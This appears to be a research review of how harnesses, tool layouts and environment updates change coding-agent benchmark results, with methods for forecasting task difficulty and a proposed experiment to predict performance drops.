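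Large drops in success are less likely to be random variation between runs. On the modified websites that Yin and colleagues tested, far more tasks went from success to failure than the reverse, whereas rerunning an unchanged agent produces roughly equal numbers of each.

The number of tasks also limits how small a difference a study can detect. Two runs on the 45 hardest tasks have different outcomes on only about six, so a study would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

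### Small gaps in other comparisons

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, once each. Pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses, and only the 8-point gap between Goose and OpenCode was close to statistical significance.

The differences in token use look much larger. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, the count per solved task was about 28,000 tokens for Goose and about 1.15 million for OpenCode, or 41 times as many. But Goose's count probably leaves out most of the history that harnesses normally resend at every step, which would inflate the ratio. It averages only about 750 tokens per turn, and even mini-SWE-agent sent almost twice that in the first call of a run in Liu and Han's study. Liu and Han priced every run from the same kinds of token counts, and their largest gap in cost per task was a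 factor of 3 to 4. On other models the gap was under 10%.

Vats and Golev also report that each harness fails in its own way, whichever model it runs. The pattern is clearest for OpenHands-SDK, the only harness with runs labelled as verification failures (6 with one model and 8 with the other). The contrast between the other two harnesses is weaker. Reasoning failure was the most common label for both OpenCode (15 and 16 runs) and Goose (20 and 15), although Vats and Golev describe OpenCode as running out of time. OpenCode had no turn limit, so its runs could not be labelled as exceeding one. All these labels are post hoc, although a fixed rule assigned them.

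A larger comparison comes from Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, who ran three models in three harnesses on 642 repaired software tasks. Pi, like OpenCode, has structured tools. These are the pass rates:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Dan and colleagues split the variance in outcomes by source. The task explains 31.7%, the model 2.65% and the harness 0.29%. Harness effects that differ between models explain another 0.36%, and the remaining 65.0% is unexplained.

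The harness's 0.29% share of the variance means that the harnesses' average scores typically differ from the overall mean by about 1.3 points. The share sounds negligible partly because each run either passes or fails. At an average pass rate of 94%, the variance of a single run's outcome is 0.94 × 0.06, or about 0.056. The harness's share of that is 0.00016, whose square root is 0.013. The same calculation gives 3.9 points for the model. Both differences are small partly because most scores are near 100%.

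The average also obscures Inkling's drop of 7.5 points from OpenCode to Pi, because it includes two models whose scores hardly changed. The 0.29% would mislead a developer who uses Inkling.

Some of the unexplained 65% could come from harnesses that reliably help on some tasks and hurt on others. Each model attempted each task only once in each harness, so distinguishing these effects from chance would require repeated runs, like those of Liu and Han.

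### Equal capability, different behaviour

Replacing every tool probably has little effect because the replacement usually preserves what the agent can do. A model can use the command line to do anything a structured search or editing tool does. This fits the pattern on tool servers, where removing a tool did little harm if its function moved elsewhere.

*The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six arrangements of tools that have nearly the same capability. The simplest offers only the command line. Others add basic reading and editing tools, a search tool that accepts plain English, or a place to write notes or hypotheses. The search tool is the same model running ordinary search commands, so it adds no new source of information. In the last arrangement, the agent works entirely by writing Python code. Three models attempted 65 tasks ten times in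 each arrangement, for a total of 11,700 runs.

Each model solved about the same share of attempts in every setup, but some setups changed how it worked. With the English search tool, all three models read a wider range of files across repeated attempts and found over 11% more of the relevant ones, along with more irrelevant ones. Their final fixes were hardly more varied. Writing Python took 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens, because a model can combine several operations in one block of code. The notes made little difference, since the models mostly wrote down what they would have reasoned anyway.

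Basic tools made success more consistent. Xu and colleagues measured the chance that nine attempts at a task all succeed:

| Model | Command line only | With basic tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 2.0% | 9.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.6% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 28.3% |

The share of tasks an agent solves nine times in a row can rise while its average success rate stays level. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would do this on about 0.2% of tasks, but an agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest would do it on 50%. Xu and colleagues suggest that basic tools prevent slips such as malformed commands and broken edits, which the weakest model makes most often. The weakest model's gain of 7.4 points corresponds to only about five of the 65 tasks, but it held up when they ran three times as many attempts.

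Rerun variation therefore depends partly on the harness. A comparison needs reruns in both harnesses, because the variation measured in one may be higher or lower than in the other.

The arrangement of tools also predicted some changes in behaviour for all three models, such as reading more widely when they had the search tool. But with the basic tools, Qwen used fewer tokens, while the two stronger models, which had been combining several commands in one step, used more.

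### Pairings that do matter

Liu and Han found two clear exceptions to the small average effect, both involving OpenCode. These are its pass rates minus those of mini-SWE-agent:

| Model | Tasks | Difference in points | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 445 | −9.2 | −12.3 to −6.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 445 | −4.7 | −7.8 to −1.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 391 | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 445 | +1.8 | +0.4 to +3.2 |
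| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45 hardest | +14 | +7 to +23 |

OpenCode was clearly worse for one model and clearly better for another, so a single quality score for a harness cannot predict both results. The last two rows show that even knowing both the model and the harness is not enough without knowing the kind of task.

For Qwen3.8-27B, Liu and Han point to the limit on the length of a single response. When the model exceeds it, Claude Code asks it to continue and OpenCode does not. Reaching the limit ended 34 OpenCode runs, 33 of which failed. Liu and Han then raised the limit and repeated the 73 tasks where OpenCode had reached it. Passes rose from 86 to 99 of 146 attempts, a gain that could be due to chance. That is six or seven more passes per round of 73 tasks, or about 1.5 points on the full set, so the limit probably explains only part of OpenCode's deficit.

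Training may produce larger exceptions. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan in which models fine-tuned on runs from one harness lost as much as 29 points in another, while the models they started from varied far less between harnesses. The agents that Lv and colleagues trained on a fixed set of tools are a similar case. Whether a harness matches the one used in training is a relational feature that a developer who knows the training data can check in advance.

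The strongest evidence that a swap can do harm comes from Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. Their benchmark gives an agent a chain of 20 requests on one software project. Each request starts a new conversation but builds on the code left by the earlier ones, including any mistakes. Four models attempted 58 chains in four harnesses. The table gives the number of chains in which the final code passed every hidden test:

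| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Codex CLI | OpenHands SDK | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39 | 31 | 34 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 | 28 | 32 | 23 |
| Kimi K3 | 30 | 27 | 28 | 22 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 32 | 15 | 22 | 24 |

Models did clearly worse in the other harness than in mini-SWE-agent in five of the twelve comparisons, and clearly better in none. Three of the five involve GLM-5.3-Flash. In Codex CLI, it failed 18 chains that it had completed in mini-SWE-agent and completed one that it had failed there. GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenHands SDK lost three chains and gained three, which looks like the ordinary variation between reruns.

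The twelve comparisons are not independent, because each model's three results share one mini-SWE-agent run. A lucky run there would make the other three harnesses all look worse. Cuadron and Gupta made eight attempts per chain in mini-SWE-agent for their main results, so they could use the other seven to check this. Luck probably doesn't explain GLM-5.3-Flash's loss in Codex CLI, but it might explain some of the smaller gaps.

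Chains may also magnify small effects. An agent that fails 4% of requests completes all twenty in a chain 44% of the time (0.96²⁰), while one that fails 5% does so 36% of the time. A harness effect that is barely detectable on single tasks could therefore lower the completion rate on chains by 8 points.

Cuadron and Gupta call GLM-5.3-Flash's sensitivity a property of the model, because it broke previously passing tests more often in all three other harnesses. But Liu and Han tested the same model on their 45 hardest tasks and found no similar drop in performance. It solved 20 and 18 tasks in its mini-SWE-agent runs, 22 and 19 in its Claude Code runs, and 18 in each OpenCode run. The studies used different harnesses and tasks, so a model that is sensitive in one set of harnesses may be stable in another.

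### Context pressure as a warning sign

These exceptions would be less of a problem if something measurable predicted them. The best candidate is context pressure, which occurs when a task's history nearly fills the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of one harness, Yuj. The first shows the model its full history and stops when the window is full. The second starts shortening old tool results when the window is about half full, always keeping the newest four intact. It also tells the model to change its approach when it repeats a failing command, and it corrects a few predictable command errors. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B attempted 169 SWE-bench tasks with three window sizes:

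| Window in tokens | Solved with full history | Solved with shortened history | Only with shortened | Only with full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 | 34 | 5 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 | 20 | 9 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 | 9 | 10 |

The advantage shrank as the window grew. With the largest window, fewer than 1% of runs reached the limit, and the two configurations had different results on 11% of tasks, each doing better on about half of them. These differences look like the variation you would get from rerunning the same configuration, though Lewis did not rerun either one. With the smallest window, the split was 34 to 5, which cannot plausibly be chance.

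The pattern held for other models and tasks. With the smallest window, the second configuration raised the number of complete solutions from 22 to 53 for Devstral, from 32 to 54 for Qwen3.8 and from 16 to 25 for Nemotron. On 316 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, chosen because they require a lot of reading, Qwen3.6 went from 31 to 72 solutions with a small window but from 101 to 99 with a large one. The experiment tests the second configuration as a whole, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from shortening the history.

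Pressure on the context window does not by itself predict that the harness will change the result. Qwen3.8-27B overflowed its window in 11 of 45 runs in mini-SWE-agent, while the two harnesses that condense the history lost at most one run this way. Yet the model solved 17 and 18 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 19 and 20 in Claude Code and 17 and 14 in OpenCode. Most overflows were on tasks the model also failed in the other two harnesses. Tasks that need a lot of reading are often hard for other reasons, which extra room does not fix. The same happened on FeatureBench, a harder set of programming tasks, where shortening the history in a tight window nearly doubled the average share of target tests passed but raised complete solutions only from 2 to 3 out of 183.

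Pressure is also not necessary for an effect. On FeatureBench, the average share of tests passed was higher with the second configuration in the wide window too (30.7% compared with 23.9%), although the two configurations ran different versions of the harness code. OpenCode did worse with Qwen3.8-27B partly because a limit other than the window size cut off responses.

A better rule may be that the harness matters when the model could otherwise solve the task but the run reaches a limit that the two harnesses handle differently. These limits can be found in the settings and include the context window size, the maximum response length and the time allowed for a command. Pi, for instance, has no time limit on single commands, and four of Cuadron and Gupta's chains stalled in one command for over two hours.

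How often a model reaches a limit has to be measured by running it, but runs in one harness may be enough to forecast results in another. In Claude Code's logs for Qwen3.8-27B, 52 runs contain cut-off responses, about 12% of the larger task set. Someone who also knew that OpenCode does not continue such responses could have predicted a loss of up to about 12 points before running OpenCode. Nobody made that forecast, and the later test with a higher limit suggests that it would have been right partly for the wrong reason.

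Lewis writes that one cannot know at the start of a long task whether the context window will fill. This is true of a new task, but Lewis had already run each task with a large window and measured its reading demand, the amount of text the model read before its first edit. Dividing this demand by the size of a smaller window gives a ratio that can be calculated before testing the agent in that window. Lewis used the ratio to estimate the reading demand at which half of the runs fill the window before any edit. This threshold was more than twice as high in the second configuration.

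The estimate describes completed runs. A held-out forecast could use reading demand measured with Qwen3.6 to predict which of the 169 tasks Devstral would fail with a full history but solve with a shortened one. The forecast would have to beat a simpler rule that ignores reading demand and picks the tasks Qwen3.6 itself solved only with the shortened history. It should also exclude tasks that Devstral fails even in a wide window, and identifying them would take one more run of each task.

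## Forecasting difficulty before any agent is run

Reading demand may help forecast which tasks will fill a model's context window, but measuring it takes at least one run of each task. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) instead predicted how hard tasks are for agents from text that exists before an agent attempts them, and tested the predictions on held-out tasks. They used 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks in fields such as software repair, web navigation and competition mathematics, and past results from 497 agents, which combine 216 models with 90 harnesses.

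### Fitting difficulty from past results

The first step is to work out how hard each task turned out to be. Success rates alone are misleading because different agents attempt different tasks. If only weak agents attempt one task, only strong agents attempt another, and half succeed at each, the first task is easier.

Krsteski and Meyer used the logistic model, in which the chance of success depends on the agent's ability θ minus the task's difficulty β. They started from a table with a row for each agent and a column for each task. Each cell is 1 if the agent succeeded, 0 if it failed, and blank if it never attempted the task. A program then searched for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the filled cells.

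If the abilities are already known, the best estimate of a task's difficulty is the value at which the expected number of successes equals the actual number. Suppose agents with abilities 1, 0 and −1 attempt a task and only the first succeeds. A difficulty of β = 0.8 gives them success chances of 55%, 31% and 14%, which add up to the one success observed. If two of them had succeeded, the estimate would be −0.8. In practice the abilities are unknown too, so the program adjusts abilities and difficulties together.

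If every agent solves a task, its difficulty β has no best estimate, because a lower value always fits slightly better. Krsteski and Meyer therefore assume in advance that abilities and difficulties cluster around zero, which keeps the estimates from becoming too extreme.

*CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for defensive computer security, provides an example of such a fit with current models. Eleven agents attempted each of its 250 tasks four times. On the task of median difficulty, the fitted model predicts a 77% chance of success for the strongest group of agents, 61% for the middle group and 42% for the weakest group. It predicts that even the strongest agent has less than a 50% chance of success on 66 tasks.

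The fitted difficulty reflects everything that made agents fail, such as a faulty test or a missing instruction. It also reflects some variation between reruns, because agents attempted each task only 1.2 times on average in Krsteski and Meyer's data. Krsteski and Meyer rescaled the difficulties within each benchmark, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation harder than that benchmark's average.

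### Predicting difficulty from text

For each task, the predictor starts from descriptions of the task, the environment and the actions an agent can take. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads them and writes out its reasoning about the task in at most 4,000 tokens, without acting. Krsteski and Meyer then compute several kinds of features.

The simplest is the length of the descriptions. Another is an embedding of the written reasoning, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A third measures how uncertain a small scoring model, Qwen3-8B-Base, is as it reads the reasoning. At each position, it assigns a probability p to each possible next token, and the uncertainty is the entropy

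H = −Σ p ln p.

The entropy H is 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely, and 0.06 if one has a 99% chance and the other 1%. The features summarise how H varies along the text. The full set also includes the entropies from four more scoring models, how much the five models disagree, and facts about the benchmark and the structure of the descriptions.

A linear formula turns these features into a predicted difficulty. The table shows its rank correlation with the fitted difficulty, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

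| Features | Similar tasks available for training | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the descriptions | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy from one scoring model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features | 0.399 | 0.225 |

The best of these predictions are better than chance but weak. A rank correlation of 0.399 accounts for about 16% of the variation in the tasks' ranks, and one of 0.225 for about 5%. In a second comparison, with somewhat higher correlations (0.454 and 0.277), the predictor picked the harder of two tasks from the same benchmark 68% of the time when it had similar tasks to learn from and 60% of the time on an unseen benchmark, where chance would give 50% in both cases. This is accurate enough to sort a long list of candidate tasks roughly, but not to predict whether a particular task will cause trouble.

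Accuracy also varied greatly between unseen benchmarks. The correlation of 0.277 is an average with a standard deviation of 0.26, so on some benchmarks the predicted order was probably no better than chance. The method's main advantage is that it uses fewer tokens, by Krsteski and Meyer's estimate 25 times fewer than running ten attempts at every task.

The results also can't show how much the environment contributes, because the predictor takes the descriptions of the environment, the task and the actions as a single text. Repeating the test without the environment's description would show whether it matters.

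### A high score without knowledge of the tasks

Researchers often judge difficulty predictors by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful run received a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failed run. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Krsteski and Meyer show that a useless predictor can score well on this measure.

Suppose a strong agent solves 80% of its tasks and a weak one 20%, and both attempt equally many. A predictor that gives every task the same difficulty ranks the strong agent's runs above the weak agent's. AUC compares each successful run with each failed one. In 64% of these pairs, the success comes from the strong agent and the failure from the weak one, so the ranking is right. In another 32%, both runs come from the same agent, and each tie counts as half. The AUC is therefore 0.80, although the predictor uses no information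 about the tasks.

The same thing happens in the real data:

| Difficulty assigned to each task | AUC |
|---|---|
| The fitted value | 0.937 |
| The average of its benchmark | 0.806 |
| The same value for every task | 0.715 |
| The fitted values, shuffled at random | 0.610 |

A predictor may therefore reach an AUC of 0.8 just by identifying which benchmark a task comes from, so Krsteski and Meyer report rank correlations within benchmarks instead.

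### Broken and memorised tasks

A large gap between predicted and observed difficulty may mean something is wrong with the task. If agents fail far more often than predicted, the instructions may be incomplete or the test may reject correct answers. If they succeed far more often, the models may have seen the answer in training.

Krsteski and Meyer illustrate this with two tasks from SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had already audited. The audit found that the first task's prompt lacked necessary information, and agents solved the task in 9% of attempts. Its observed difficulty was 1.46 and its predicted difficulty was 0.05, a gap of +1.41. The audit cited the second task as an example of contamination, meaning that models had seen it in training. Its observed difficulty was −0.51 and its predicted difficulty was also 0.05, a gap of −0.56.

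Both gaps have the expected sign, but the predictor gave the two tasks the same difficulty, so the observed difficulties alone would have separated them just as well. A gap of about half a standard deviation is also unremarkable when the predictor is this inaccurate. A better test would rank all the tasks in a benchmark by the size of the gap and check whether auditors find more faults near the top of that ranking than near the top of a ranking by observed difficulty. Even then, the method finds faults after agents have run, so it is not a forecast.

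### What the repository and the tests add

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the environment's contribution, because it predicts the difficulty of tasks in four programming benchmarks by adding one source of information at a time. Claude Opus 4.6 rated each task on scales such as the specialised knowledge it requires. GPT-5.4 explored the software project with a command line and rated features such as its size and how many files the fix is likely to change. This means an agent was run in the environment, but only to inspect it, not to attempt the task.

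These are the results on held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Each agent's average success rate only | 0.718 |
| Problem statement | 0.786 |
| Plus the state of the repository | 0.797 |
| Plus the tests | 0.833 |
| Plus the reference solution | 0.845 |
| Difficulty fitted from all the results | 0.945 |

The first row is the score of a predictor that knows nothing about the tasks, so gains are measured from there. The repository accounts for about 5% of the gap between the first row and the last, and the tests for about 16%. On the other three benchmarks, the repository added between 0.003 and 0.017 to the score, and the tests added between 0.001 and 0.015. Information about the environment helped on every benchmark, but only slightly. The tests define success, so they are more a part of the task than of its environment.

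Predictions were again less accurate for a benchmark left out of the training data. On SWE-bench Pro, the ratings reached an AUC of 0.696, compared with 0.571 for the models' average success rates and 0.913 for the fitted difficulties.

Ge and colleagues point out that their results cannot show whether a repository makes a task hard or only indicates how hard it is. They suggest building versions of a task that differ in one respect, which would amount to a perturbation test.

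### Would abilities still add up after a change of tools?

Ge and colleagues also split each agent's ability into one number for the model, θₘ, and one for the harness, θₛ:

P(success) = σ(θₘ + θₛ − β).

This makes it possible to predict results for a new pairing of model and harness if other agents have already used each one separately. On held-out pairings in SWE-bench Verified, the AUC was 0.930, compared with 0.852 for a predictor that uses only each task's average success rate and 0.949 for a fit to all the results.

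Prediction would be much easier if model and harness abilities still added together after a change to the tools. Changing harness s to s′ would then shift every model's log-odds of success by the same amount, θₛ′ − θₛ, on every task. A developer could measure the shift with one model and apply it to all the others. For example, if one agent's success rate on a task fell from 80% to 60%, its log-odds would have dropped by 0.98, and an agent that started at 60% should fall to about 36%.

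Ge and colleagues did not test this, because they held out new pairings but never compared a harness before and after a change to its tools. Their method treats an edited harness as a new one with no known ability, and they exclude such cases.

The evidence for additivity is also weaker than the AUC suggests. Replacing the sum θₘ + θₛ with the larger or the smaller of the two lowered the AUC only from 0.939 to 0.937, so the AUC barely distinguishes between quite different rules. In the fit across all four benchmarks, 46 of the 72 harnesses are paired with only one model. The fit can set each of these harnesses' abilities to whatever value best matches the results of its one pairing, so those pairings cannot contradict additivity.

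Direct comparisons contradict additivity. In the same fit, OpenCode's ability is 0.09 lower than mini-SWE-agent's, which should lower any model's score by at most about 2 percentage points. Liu and Han found much larger gaps between the two, and which one did better depended on the model. Ge and colleagues themselves warn that additivity may break down as developers train models for particular harnesses.

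If nobody can forecast the shift, a short test may still be enough to measure it. Ge and colleagues estimated the abilities of 30 held-out pairings by choosing the most informative task at each step. They started from the predicted ability θₘ + θₛ, which was off by 0.79 on average before the agent attempted any tasks. Estimates that started without a prediction and used randomly chosen tasks needed about 10 tasks to become as accurate. After an update, a developer could similarly start from the agent's old ability.

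### Hard tasks and unlucky runs

Some monitors predict during an agent's run whether it will fail, so that the operator can stop it early. Their published AUCs often lie between 0.85 and 0.94. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) asked in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* how much of this performance comes from recognising hard tasks.

They give the example of an agent that attempted two tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that assigns every run its task's failure rate has an AUC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Within each task, its AUC is 0.50 because it gives successful and failed runs the same score.

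In larger collections of runs, more than 99.93% of the comparisons behind the AUC are between runs that differ in task, model or both, so the overall score hardly depends on telling apart one model's runs on the same task. This percentage does not measure how much of the predictive success comes from those differences. In 80,036 runs of SWE-agent, a predictor given only each model's failure rate on each task had an AUC of 0.945 overall and 0.500 within tasks.

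An experiment on LiveClawBench, which covers ten fields of work, gives a better idea of how much predictive success comes from task difficulty alone. Predictions based on the same model's other attempts at a task had an AUC of 0.894, and adding a log of the current run raised it to 0.923. The other attempts alone therefore provide about 93% of the combined improvement over guessing, which would score 0.5. The log alone scored 0.726, largely because task difficulty can also be inferred from a log. Among runs of the same task, it scored only 0.587.

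Most of that difficulty comes from the task rather than the model. Predictions based only on the task's field and the difficulty level assigned by the benchmark's developers had an AUC of 0.826, compared with 0.568 for predictions based only on the model. The developers' levels were useful advance labels, as agents failed 31% of runs at the lowest level, 71% at the middle one and 96% at the highest.

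Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested monitors that scored between 0.50 and 0.55 within tasks early in a run. In their fixed-budget simulations on one set of programming tasks, stopping runs early helped only if that score reached about 0.84 to 0.93. The signal was stronger later in a run and clearer for weaker models.

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, found a similar pattern in about 7,000 runs by 22 models. When a model attempted a task three times, it both succeeded and failed in 22.5% of cases. In these cases, successful runs resembled other models' successful runs in their tool use more than failed runs did, but this difference was not detectable in the first half of a run.

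A forecast made before a run should therefore aim at a success rate and not at the outcome of a single attempt.

### Hard tasks are not the same as harmful changes

These three forecasting studies predict how hard a task is while its environment stays fixed, not how much a change to that environment will hurt performance. An update may make an easy task impossible but not affect a very hard one that never uses the updated tool.

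Difficulty is still a useful input because it determines how far a score can fall. Krsteski and Meyer's predictor learned from differences between tasks, and nobody has checked whether its predictions change sensibly when a parameter is renamed. Comparing its predictions from descriptions of an environment before and after an update is therefore an unproven way to forecast the harm, though its errors might partly cancel because both descriptions concern the same task.

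A brief search of recent preprints found no study that forecasts paired drops for unseen changes and agents. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) has the closest design. It takes 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks and makes 12 changed versions of each. The changes remove information, add irrelevant information or insert errors in one of four places: the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions. Ten models attempted the original and changed tasks in the Codex CLI harness.

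Every model's score fell on both benchmarks, but the starting score was a poor predictor of the size of the loss. Two models that scored 64.0 on the original APEX-Agents tasks, which come from banking, consulting and law, fell to 54.1 and 36.4. A model's loss on one benchmark also did not predict its loss on the other. The rank correlation between the two sets of relative losses is about 0.05, although each loss is uncertain because there were 25 tasks per benchmark. On the tool servers in MCPEvol-Bench, by contrast, three models' losses were similar under two sets of changes.

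The place of a change was more informative than its type. Two changes to the same place, such as the written procedures, tended to hurt sets of tasks that were more alike than those hurt by two changes of the same type. But changes to the procedures did the most harm on APEX-Agents, while changes to the user's request did the most harm on Toolathlon, a set of office and software tasks, so a forecaster could not assume that the ranking from one would hold on the other. Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should measure robustness directly in the environment where they will use an agent.

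Other studies have carried out parts of the experiment. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) keeps the task, harness and time limit fixed, changes only which release of an application the agent uses, and traces differences in success to properties of the interface. Its score counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, which hides part of the harm done by a change of release. An agent whose chance of success per attempt falls from 70% to 50% would drop only from 97% to 88% on this measure.

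*Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) compares different arrangements of the same tools across nine models. Merging all the tools lowered success by a median of 19 points, while splitting them did little harm. Spreading one action over several dependent calls caused the largest losses in older models, but the newest models could handle it. A program could identify these differences by comparing two tool schemas before any agent is run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that its tests do not yet include changes to tool schemas, interface versions or page layouts.

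### The missing experiment

The experiment would predict the paired drop for each agent and change, averaged over repeated runs. Researchers would first fit θ and β from runs in the unchanged environment. They would then estimate the added difficulty γ from features of the change:

γ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

predicted drop = σ(θ − β) − σ(θ − β − γ).

Some of the features x would describe the environment, such as the type of edit, the number of added tools, the change in the minimum number of calls, and whether the change raises an error. Others would describe how the environment relates to the agent, such as whether the new interface appeared before the model's training cutoff and whether the agent's input channel shows the change. Researchers would have to record all of them before the runs.

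Suppose the fit gives a weight of 0.6 to changes that raise no error and 0.1 to each added tool. An update that adds two tools and alters an existing one without raising an error would have γ = 0.8. An agent's chance of success should then fall from 80% to 64%.

The researchers would fit the weights on one set of changes and agents and test them on another. Holding out single edits would make the test too easy if similar edits remain in the training set, so they should hold out whole kinds of change, such as every deletion, and all of one developer's models. The hardest test would combine an unseen kind of change with an unseen agent in an unseen environment.

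The forecast would have to beat simpler rules. One predicts the same average drop for every agent. Another uses a single γ for all changes, so its prediction depends only on the starting success rate. A third uses only the type of edit. If the unseen agent has been tested on other changes, a fourth could use its average drop on those.

Forecasts should be scored on their error in predicting the drop in performance. If they were scored on predicting which runs fail after the change, a predictor using only how difficult each task was before the update could have an AUC above 0.9 even when the update did no harm. Researchers should also compare predicted and actual drops separately for each agent, so that a predictor can't score well just by identifying which agents are fragile rather than which changes are harmful.

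The experiment is expensive because an agent's results vary between reruns. If the success rate is near 70%, measuring one agent's drop under one change with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 160 runs before the change and 160 after, such as 20 tasks attempted eight times each. For 60 changes and eight agents, that is about 154,000 runs. Ge and colleagues cite a price of $350 to $500 for one pass through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. At that rate, the experiment would cost roughly $108,000 to $154,000, though changes tested on the same tasks could share their "before" runs, which would save almost half.

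The sample should include ordinary updates that are probably harmless and some sham updates that change nothing. The average drop for the sham updates should be close to zero, and any spread around zero would show how much of the other drops could be due to chance. A first version could take less work by using BreakingWeb's existing paired runs.
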